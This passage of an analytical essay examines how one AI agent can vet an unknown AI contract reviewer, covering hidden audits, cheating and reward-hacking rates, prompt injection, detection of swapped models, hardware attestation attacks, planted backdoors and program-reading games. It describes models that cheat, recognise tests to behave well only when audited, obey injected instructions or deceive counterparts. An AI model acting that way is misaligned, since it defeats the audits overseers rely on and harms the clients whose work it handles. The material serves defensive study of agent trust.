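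The planner should repeat its challenges and vary them slightly, particularly if one mistake can spoil the whole job. If a reviewer reads each clause correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a whole 20-clause contract correctly only 54% of the time.

### Small temptations and large ones

The planner can test for honesty in a similar way, by giving the reviewer a chance to cheat and seeing whether it does. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, argues that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse behavior when the stakes are higher (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

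Passing small tests does not show that a counterparty can be trusted when the stakes are high. A reviewer that would sell a secret worth 1,000, but would not risk its reputation for 10, passes every small test. As in the ten-round game, only a large temptation that the reviewer believes is real would expose it.

### Hidden audits

Tests can still deter a reviewer whose character they don't reveal, if it never knows which jobs are tests. Suppose that a share *a* of the jobs are audits, meaning contracts the planner has made up so that it will notice any cheating. By cheating, the reviewer gains 10 on a real job and loses 90 on an audit, where the 90 covers its deposit and the business it will no longer get. If it can't tell the two apart, its expected result from cheating is

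(1 − *a*) × 10 − *a* × 90 = 10 − 100*a*,

which is negative only if *a* is above 10%. More than one job in ten must therefore be an audit. For a gain of *g* and a penalty of *P*, the share has to exceed *g*/(*g* + *P*), the same form as the planner's own break-even condition.

The audits have to look like real work. If the reviewer recognises some of them, it can behave well on those and cheat on the rest, and the planner needs many more audits to make up for it:

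| Audits that the reviewer recognises | Share of jobs that must be audits |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 53% |
| All | No share is enough |

These figures assume the reviewer never mistakes a real job for an audit. If it sometimes does, it will behave well on those jobs too. The reviewer may recognise a made-up contract because the company names appear nowhere else or because it contains a suspiciously convenient secret. Given how well models recognise tests, the lower rows of the table may be more accurate for a planner that writes its audits carelessly.

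The audits must also look as valuable as the jobs they are meant to protect. Auditing one small contract in ten does not deter a reviewer that is waiting for a secret worth 1,000. With a penalty of 90, the planner would need more than 11 convincing fakes for each real contract of that value. That might be feasible if such contracts are rare, but a client that suddenly had a dozen of them would look odd.

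The planner could instead pick real jobs at random and have a lawyer check them afterwards. The reviewer cannot tell which jobs will be checked, because all of them are real. But a reviewer that cheats keeps its gain of 10 even if the planner catches it, so the share of jobs checked has to exceed 10/90, or one in nine. The company also suffers the harm before it finds out. And a lawyer who rereads a contract won't discover that the reviewer has sold its contents. To detect that, the planner needs a made-up contract containing a false secret, such as a merger that nobody is planning, and a way to notice if anyone acts on it.

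Audits deter only someone who knows about them and responds to the threat. The planner should therefore announce how often it audits, but not which jobs it will audit. It should send the announcement to the reviewer's operator, because the simulated merchants that Yang and colleagues studied hardly reacted to penalties until they received a reminder.

### What a probe can cost

Some facts about a counterparty can be learned only if somebody treats it badly. The planner may want to know, for example, how the reviewer would react to a late payment. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), a partner that copies its opponent's last move and one that never forgives a defection both cooperate for as long as the planner does, so the planner would have to defect to find out which one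 it has.

Suppose the game has no fixed end and the planner values each round at 95% of the one before. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. If the planner defects once as a test and then goes back to cooperating, a partner that copies its last move punishes it for one round, and the total is 59.15. Against a partner that never forgives, the planner gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 24. The test lowers the total by less than 1 in the first case and by 36 in the second. If the two kinds of partner are equally common, the average loss is about 18, or six rounds of cooperation, and few facts about how a partner responds to defection are worth that much.

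The loss is much smaller if the partner is easy to replace. If the planner can find an equally good partner for the next round at a cost of 5, it loses only 2.75 from an experiment that ends the relationship. Harsh probes therefore make the most sense in a market with many similar reviewers and the least sense with a partner that took years to find.

A hidden audit is a milder test because the reviewer still gets its usual fee. A fake bribe is riskier because an honest operator that learned of it might stop working with the planner or warn others about the planner.

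### Why it matters which model is running

The planner could save much of this effort if it knew which model the reviewer runs on, because others have already tested the common models. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often, across 25 scenarios, models exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

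The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, as the supplier's lawyers might do with a contract. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google made the model that best resisted these attacks, but it also made the model that cheated most often in the other test, so the developer's name alone is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

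Even the lowest rates matter if an agent gets many chances to cheat. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get such chances many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability is over 98%.

A model's cheating rate is only a starting point for judging the reviewer, since Vaid found that instructions and the example of other agents can also change its conduct. But models differ so much that even partial substitution matters. If an operator advertised GPT-6.2 Astra but secretly sent one job in ten to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its rate of cheating in scenarios like these would rise from 0.8% to 7%.

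### Detecting a replaced model

Mittal objects that testing an agent "says nothing about tomorrow", because its behavior can drift. Statisticians can help by checking whether two sets of text come from the same source.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a service that sells access to a model is running the genuine one. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two genuine answers agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a genuine answer and one from the service agree at only 22. The distance between the two sources is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If the service ran the genuine model, all three averages would be about 30 and the distance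 would be close to zero. To check whether 16 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the distance is at least 16.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had published. These differences don't prove that the providers cheated their customers, since a provider may compress a model to save memory, add a hidden watermark to its text, or make a mistake in the settings. But some of the services differed more from the genuine model than an entirely different model would have.

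Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested these methods against a provider that is trying to avoid detection. If the provider used a compressed model for only a fifth of its answers, the test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider. Trained classifiers were about 50% accurate at telling compressed models from the originals, which is no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name revealed at most its family, and a provider can instruct it to give a different name. A provider can also recognise standard sets of exam questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities the model gives each word works better, but many providers don't disclose them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no purely software-based method was reliable against a determined provider.

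More recent work has made partial substitution easier to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that honest providers use different settings, for example for how much randomness the model puts into its choice of words. Such settings make all of a service's answers a little more or less surprising, whereas a second model produces individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever write. The test scores every answer by

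*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where the surprise of an answer is larger the less probable its words are under the advertised model. It then adjusts the assumed randomness until the scores average zero, which removes most of the effect of the settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. If more than about five to eight out of 200 do so, depending on the model and the type of request, it flags the service.

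When a provider replaced 10% of its answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. An adapted version of the 2024 test caught none of the substitutions it faced under the same conditions. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The test also needs a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep them private.

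### What checks of identity miss

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to leading models, which attract customers with low prices or by serving countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used 17 such resellers in 187 academic papers. The study tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the style of the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, two of the resellers sold a model as OpenAI's GPT-5 that resembled a small, freely available Chinese model.

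The method of matching styles was fairly accurate. In a trial with known models, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The weight the planner should give a failed check depends on how common substitution is. If half of all services substitute, a service that fails the check has about a 97% chance of being dishonest. If one in twenty does, the chance is only 62.5%, because there are many more honest services to set off false alarms.

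A check of identity and a test of ability can also give opposite results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through the official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. What one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini failed the identity check and resembled Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored only 3% on competition mathematics, compared with 14% for the genuine GPT-4o mini, but it scored 43% on hard science questions, close to the genuine model's 45%, so a customer that tested only science would not have noticed the difference. The planner therefore needs both kinds of test, and it has to repeat them because a service that passes once may later change.

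Contract reviewers are harder to check than bare models because each operator adds its own instructions and tools. Mei and colleagues found that their test flagged one service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although its provider had disclosed that it added its own instructions. The planner would do better to compare the reviewer's answers with the reviewer's earlier ones, another use that Gao and colleagues propose for their test. This needs no copy of the model and would also detect many changes of instructions.

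Regular comparisons would keep old evidence about the reviewer relevant for longer. Without them, a 5% weekly chance of replacement left the planner only 34% sure after 21 weeks that it was still dealing with the same reviewer. If the planner runs a weekly comparison that catches a replacement 77% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of an unnoticed replacement stays below 2% as long as no comparison raises an alarm.

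This calculation assumes that the reviewer has been completely replaced and that the replacement changes its ordinary writing. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, often causes detectable changes in ordinary writing too. Gao and colleagues could usually detect from encyclopaedia text that a model had been trained further on computer code. But an added instruction to leave out awkward clauses whenever a particular supplier is involved might not affect any other contracts, and a test that doesn't mention that supplier would miss it.

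### Systems that span several organisations

So far the planner has had one reviewer to test, but that reviewer may pass work to other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can then arise from interactions between agents, which no single organisation's controls cover. They list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the remaining research gaps.

Such a failure can happen without a bad agent. Suppose each agent in a chain resends a request every 30 seconds until it gets an answer, which is sensible when messages sometimes get lost. If an answer takes 100 seconds, the planner sends its request four times. If the reviewer treats each request as a new job and resends its own requests to a subcontractor in the same way, the subcontractor gets 16 requests, and an agent one step further along gets 64. Each company could test its own agent with a partner that answers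 quickly and find nothing wrong.

The planner's company can't run the test that would reveal this failure, because it has no right to experiment on the other companies' systems and may not know which companies are involved. It can build stand-ins for their agents, but these will behave as the company expects the real agents to behave, and the failure comes from behaviour nobody expected. The number of combinations is also an obstacle, since ten companies that each have three versions of their agent in use can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different systems, and each update creates more.

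A shared test environment would let companies test their actual agents against one another using made-up contracts and play money. They could delay messages, plant a dishonest agent, or run the same situation a hundred times, none of which they could safely do with real customers. The companies wouldn't have to reveal their models or instructions to one another, since the agents would only exchange messages. Simulated markets such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace show that this is technically feasible.

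Competitors have cooperated on testing before. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and each found weaknesses. Anthropic also rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned with safety goals than its own models, a finding that is more credible coming from a rival. According to The Decoder, both companies described these as artificial stress tests that don't necessarily reflect real use. They also tested the models separately and did not study how their agents would behave together.

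Joint tests have the weaknesses of other tests and some of their own. Agents may recognise the test environment, and a company could enter a more careful agent than the one it sells. The results also become outdated when any participant changes its model, so the companies would have to agree to report changes and test again. A group of firms with a common contract could enforce such a rule. But a planner that finds its reviewer in a public directory is not part of such a group, and nobody can require the reviewer's unknown subcontractors to take part in a test.

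## Verified identity and inspection of the counterparty's program

A stranger can prove some facts about itself even at a first meeting. Engineers call a checkable statement about an agent an attestation. Here are five things the reviewer might prove, from the least informative to the most:

| What the reviewer proves | How it proves it | What the planner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| It holds a certain key | Digital signature | Who gave it the key |
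| A certain principal stands behind it | Credential signed by a bank, government or other issuer | Whether the principal is honest and competent |
| Its principal permits an action | Signed mandate | Whether it will use the permission well |
| A certain model and program did the work | Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof | Whether the work is correct |
| How its program decides | The planner reads the program | What a language model will do with new inputs |

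### Who holds the key

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their internet address and the name they send. An impostor can fake both, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out. According to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), the security company DataDome found that about 80% of the sites it tested let agents with fake identities through. The article also cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders, 46% of whom still used shared keys for their agents. A shared key works like a password, so anyone who steals it can pose as the agent.

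An agent computes a digital signature from the text of a request, using a private key that it never sends. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the text. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how merchants use this method to recognise shopping agents. The merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the agent's public key to check the signature against that text. The check fails if anyone changed a signed detail on the way. Cloudflare, whose method Visa's protocol builds on, also makes each signature expire and work only once, so a thief can't resend an old request.

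The signature by itself shows only that someone with the private key signed the request. Merchants look up the key in Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's claim that this process ensures the request comes from "a trustworthy source" therefore depends on how carefully Visa chooses which agents to approve.

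Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one job, because the same model can behave differently in different sessions. An ID could link to test results, past incidents, and any agents that the instance created. A reader can trust the ID only if nobody altered it in transit, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the agent that presents it, and the author deserves trust. Encryption and signatures can deal with alteration and forgery. The ID also has to be tied to the agent's individual messages, so that an attacker can't attach a good agent's ID to a bad agent.

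Chan and colleagues leave open when an author deserves trust and how IDs would work for agents that people run on their own machines. They also acknowledge that an owner can lend an ID.

### Which principal stands behind the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for checking somebody's legal identity and linking it to an agent, as a number plate links a car to its driver. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit.

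Companies sell such checks as "Know Your Agent", after the Know Your Customer checks that banks carry out. Sumsub (2026) says that instead of trusting agents themselves, its product relies on "verifying the humans behind them". It can ask the person responsible to prove that they are present before a risky step such as a large payout. Shufti's product gives each agent a credential that expires and that the issuer can cancel (Help Net Security, *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions*, 2026). The credit-rating company Experian was still developing a similar scheme when The Paypers published *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce*. These descriptions come from the sellers, so they are evidence only of what the products are meant to do.

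Biometric Update's *Indicio* illustrates the problem with an imaginary traveller, Sarah, who gives her household's AI assistant her frequent-flyer login. The assistant then redeems 120,000 miles. The airline can't tell whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder was behind it, because the login is the same in each case. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, wants a bank or government to issue Sarah a signed credential, which she would use to authorise her agent's own key. By September 2026 the company had shown an AI agent checking a person's credential, but not two unfamiliar agents checking each other's authority. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have demonstrated agents from different organisations doing that in a prototype.

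The contract reviewer probably acts for a company, which makes the check harder. According to a World Bank report described by Biometric Update, national identity systems are good at confirming which person approved an agent's action, but proving that an agent represents a particular company still needs work.

If the planner learns who the operator is, the planner's company can sue the operator or warn other clients about it, and the operator can't easily escape by taking a new name. But the credential doesn't list the operator's other customers, so it wouldn't show whether the reviewer also works for the supplier. It also isn't evidence of ability, since an operator with a verified identity can still run a weak reviewer. A dishonest operator might also register a company with no assets, which would have little to lose if sued.

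### What the agent may do

A mandate is a signed statement of what a principal permits its agent to do, such as book an aisle seat for up to $1,500. If the mandate names the amount, the seller and the transaction, nobody can use it for a different purchase. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, began work on common standards for such permissions, starting from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that an agent needs a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a person who can withdraw that authority at any time.

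Mandates suit payments because a merchant or bank can refuse a request that exceeds them. They are less useful for confidential documents. The planner could permit the reviewer to read a contract and forbid it to share the text, but once the text is on the reviewer's machine, nobody else can block the sharing, so the mandate would matter only in a later dispute.

Permission to act also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act sensibly. Meta employees who tested the company's Muse agent complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. The site could have refused the booking if it had required a mandate. But if the tester had given Muse a general mandate to book rooms up to that price, the site would have had no grounds to refuse.

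A service can check a mandate only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses that some agents will work through the customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer.

### Companies that turn agents away

United Airlines decided in November 2026 to require written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys on its website or app, even if a person approves every step. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* describes the new terms. United was not yet working with any outside agent. Its contract with passengers also lets it cancel bookings that agents make.

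In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United warned that sharing a login with an agent can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases. It also pointed out that passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing banned. But United had commercial reasons too. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said "I don't want to create another middleman", and an analyst told CBS News that searches by bots cost airlines money. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous United thinks unknown agents are.

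United has not explained how it detects agents. If it relies on agents to identify themselves, the ban will mostly exclude those that follow rules and miss those that pose as the customer.

Amazon blocked Muse, but Walmart formed a partnership with it, according to CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Delta lets an agent book through a customer's account and holds the customer responsible for the agent's actions. The airline then doesn't have to judge the agent, provided the customer did authorise it. Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and two payment-software companies were testing "Know Your Agent" controls, according to *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026).

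### Which model and code are running

A valid identity does not stop an operator from secretly swapping the model, as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. Some schemes try to prevent this by recording a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. But a hash that an issuer merely vouches for doesn't show which file the operator is running today. Ramil and colleagues also propose comparing the agent's behaviour with that of its declared model, but this has the same weaknesses as other statistical tests for a replaced model.

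Secure hardware can connect the hash to the running program. The processor sets aside a protected part of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and computes the hash of the program that starts there. The planner sends a new random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The planner then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program somebody has already tested. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old reply. The program can also create an encryption key in the protected memory and have the processor sign it, so the planner can send the contract in a form that only this program can read.

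The planner could then rely on published tests of the program, because it would know the same program was reading its contract. If the program could send out only the summary, and only the planner could read the summary, the operator would also find it hard to steal the contract's text. The program could still leave a clause out of the summary.

Secure hardware is more vulnerable if the operator, whom the planner doesn't trust, has the machine on its own premises. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between processor and memory and recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an operator could sign a false statement about what it is running. The attack is harder if the machine is in an independent cloud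 company's data centre, but the planner then has to trust that company.

A cryptographic proof of computation does not require a special processor. The operator publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, without revealing them. With each answer, the operator sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. The planner can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the computation, and a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing.

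But producing the proof is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Newer systems may well be faster, but a reviewer that normally answers in seconds would have to charge much more if each answer required a proof.

Neither method shows that the summary is correct. The weak reviewer could prove that it runs the cheap model it advertises and still get the summary wrong. An attestation also covers only what the hardware measured or the operator committed to. If the program loads its instructions later, or sends part of the work to another company's model, the planner needs separate evidence about those instructions or that model.

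### Whether the issuer deserves trust

Nearly all these methods require trusting a third party, such as Visa, a passport office, a chip manufacturer, or whoever tested the program. A common objection is that a certificate only moves the trust problem from the agent to the issuer.

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues cites evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. This can happen if dishonest sites are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful, and an issuer certifies everyone who applies. If 40% of careful reviewers apply and 80% of weak ones do, only a third of the certified reviewers are careful, compared with three-quarters of the others. At the earlier success rates of 95% for careful reviewers and 40% for weak ones, a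 certified reviewer is right 58% of the time and an uncertified one 81%. A planner that needs a reviewer to be right 71% of the time should then hire only reviewers without a certificate.

Even an honest issuer's information can be wrong or out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's testing.

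One of Mittal's three answers to the objection is that an issuer should publish a test that others can repeat and a signed record of the results, so that nobody has to accept the issuer's judgement. The issuer should also enter the results in a public log that it can't change without being noticed. Web browsers already use such logs to expose authorities that issue false website certificates.

Another answer is to make certificates optional. They save customers from repeating one another's tests, but a planner that trusts no issuer can still run its own tests on the reviewer. Mittal concludes that a corrupt issuer only takes away this saving, which is true if the planner knows the issuer is corrupt. But a planner that believes a false certificate may hire a reviewer it would otherwise have refused. In the earlier example, where a good summary gains 4 and a bad one loses 10, the company loses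 4.4 on average by hiring a weak reviewer.

Mittal's remaining answer is to make dishonesty expensive for the issuer, which could post a bond to compensate customers if repeating the test shows that it inflated the result. Customers can also compare the certificate with their own experience. Suppose an issuer certifies that a reviewer is right 91% of the time when the true rate is 55%. After ten jobs, the planner will typically have received five or six good summaries. A reviewer that was right 91% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of producing six or fewer, so the planner could soon tell that something was wrong.

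This comparison, like a bond, fails if bad summaries go unnoticed. If the planner notices only one in ten of them, it will see errors in 4.5% of this reviewer's work, and the inflated 91% will look too low.

Mittal concedes that the three answers do not cover everything. A reviewer and an issuer that collude can profit until customers have seen enough results. A public log exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tests, such as a set that contains only short contracts. Repeating tests costs money. Some abilities are hard to test reproducibly, for instance because the questions have to stay secret, and customers then have to trust the issuer. Contract review may be one of these, because operators can train their models on the answers if the issuer publishes its test contracts, and outsiders can't repeat the test if it doesn't.

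### Programs that read each other

The planner would need less help from issuers if it and the reviewer could read each other's programs. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this limiting case in 2004, using games in which each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other before choosing a move.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When they play only once and can't see each other's programs, defecting is better whatever the other player does. But suppose both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both then cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other will defect, leaving the first with at most 1, so neither can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this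 a program equilibrium. The cooperation doesn't depend on reputation or future meetings.

The program is brittle because it compares the programs' text, not their behaviour. If one company adds a comment or a space, both programs defect, although each would still cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The players therefore have to agree on every character in advance, and strangers who meet through a directory haven't done so. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation is only one possible outcome.

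In 2014, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a sturdier program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects, so the other program can't exploit it by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each needs a proof about the other. Let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. If *S* has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so *S* will be true. The formal system in which they search can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. Both programs therefore find a proof of *S* and cooperate. This works even if different companies wrote the two programs in different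 languages. Real programs can't search for ever, but Andrew Critch later proved that cooperation is still possible if each stops after a long enough search.

Caspar Oesterheld described a version in 2019 that needs no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players use it, each simulation starts another one inside it, but on average the chain ends after 20 steps, when one of the copies cooperates without simulating. All the others copy that move, so both players cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.2, well below the 3 that each player gets when both cooperate.

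All these results assume that the program a player shows is the one it uses. Outside a tournament with a trusted organiser, the players would need secure hardware or a cryptographic proof to verify this.

### Limits of reading a program

No general procedure can predict what every possible program will do, because a program could run the procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicted. Many individual programs are still easy to check, particularly if their authors want them to be. But FairBot defects whenever it can't find a proof that its counterparty will cooperate, so it will defect against some programs that would have cooperated.

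A language model is much harder to read than the programs in these games. The ordinary code that runs it is fairly short and similar from model to model. Its behaviour comes mainly from billions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "leave out clauses that embarrass this supplier". A planner with the weights could run its own copy of the model on as many contracts as it liked, without the operator knowing. This would be a better test than it could otherwise run, but it would show only how the model behaved on those contracts.

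Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's developer can plant a secret trigger so that no practical amount of testing will find an input that sets it off. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, examining the weights does not help either.

A model's behavior also depends on what it reads after inspection. If the supplier's lawyers hide an instruction in the contract, the reviewer may obey it, even though its weights and code are exactly those the planner approved. No one can check every possible instruction in advance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different passages of just ten tokens.

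Openness can also help an exploiter. A reviewer that can read the planner's program may find the highest fee the planner would accept and ask for exactly that. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. It can defect safely because it has read the other program. Access to a language model's weights can also help an attacker. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to compute strings of text that made the models carry out harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on models whose weights were secret.

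Agents may be able to cooperate without revealing their full programs. Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that two players can cooperate when each sees only a single number measuring how different they are. Each player cooperates if the number is small enough, and in experiments simple neural networks learned to do this. But someone has to compute the number honestly, and a planner and a reviewer may not look very similar because their jobs differ, even if both would cooperate.

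Language models can already play games in which the players submit programs. In 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models could predict and classify strategies from their code. They also had models write programs to play against one another and revise them over repeated games. Being able to read each other's code made cooperation possible, and some models wrote cooperative programs, but others wrote programs that maximised their own payoff or deceived the other player.

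The programs in these experiments were short, and their text determined how they would play. A planner and a reviewer could use such a program for the part of their deal that follows fixed rules, such as holding the fee and the bond until an agreed judge gives a verdict, then paying them out. Both could read the program before they started. The summary would still come from a language model, whose behaviour neither can work out by reading its code.

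## Dealing with a counterparty that remains unknown

After every practical check, the planner may still not know what the reviewer wants or can do. Even if nobody cheats, this ignorance can keep two parties from making a deal that would benefit both.

### Deals that never happen

Suppose the reviewer's quality is known and only the fee is left to settle. A summary is worth *v* to the planner's company and costs the reviewer *c* to produce. Each side knows its own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both could gain whenever *v* exceeds *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can bring about every such deal if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them.

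The planner can get a lower fee by understating *v*, and the reviewer can get a higher one by overstating *c*. Both incentives to lie can be removed by charging the planner the reviewer's stated cost and paying the reviewer the planner's stated value, because neither side's statement then affects its own price. But each side now receives the whole gain, *v* − *c*, so together they receive twice what the deal produces, and somebody else has to pay the difference. This subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller one is enough.

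Without a subsidy, the best procedure for these values is for both sides to name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the planner's price is at least as high as the reviewer's. In equilibrium, the planner offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the reviewer asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the planner offers 0.48 and the reviewer asks for 0.52, so they do not trade, even though a fee of 0.5 would have benefited both.

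To calculate the loss, let *d* = *v* − *c*. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for positive values, so the gains available are the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure yields only the gains from deals with *d* above a quarter, which are the same integral from 1/4 to 1, or 9/64. This is 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. The two sides miss 44% of the deals worth making, but these are the least valuable ones.

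A marketplace that controls all the trade and maximises its own profit does more damage. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker allows a deal only if the buyer's value *v* exceeds the seller's cost *c* by at least a half. These deals produce only half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of that.

The theorem assumes that the two ranges overlap and that every value within them is possible. If the reviewer's cost could only be 1 or 4 and the planner's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile deal. Even rough knowledge of the other side's costs can therefore help a lot. Competition can too. According to the textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the loss per trader approaches zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This problem matters little to a planner that can choose among fifty reviewers, although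 the planner still has to find out which of them are competent.

### When bargaining ends in a fight

Failure to agree does more harm if the alternative is a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. In Fearon's example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

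Fearon's main explanation for why they may fight anyway is that each side has private information about its strength or determination and a reason to misstate it. To extend the example, suppose the first state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and there is a one in four chance that the second state is tough, meaning war would cost it only $5. A tough state values war at $45 and rejects anything less. If the first state offers $45, it always has peace and keeps $55. If it offers $30, it keeps $70 when the second state accepts and gets the equivalent of $30 when they fight, an average of $60. So it offers $30, and a quarter of the time there is a war. A tough state can't prevent this by announcing that it is tough, because the announcement is cheap talk.

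In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew much more about both armies. Russia refused to make real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. States rarely correct such mistakes by publishing what they know, since an enemy could use the information in a war. They can show resolve by mobilising troops, but doing so creates a risk of war.

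Fearon points out that economists explain lawsuits in much the same way. If the planner's company and the reviewer's operator disagreed over a bad summary, each would have evidence the other had not seen and a reason to exaggerate it. They might then spend more on lawyers than the summary was worth.

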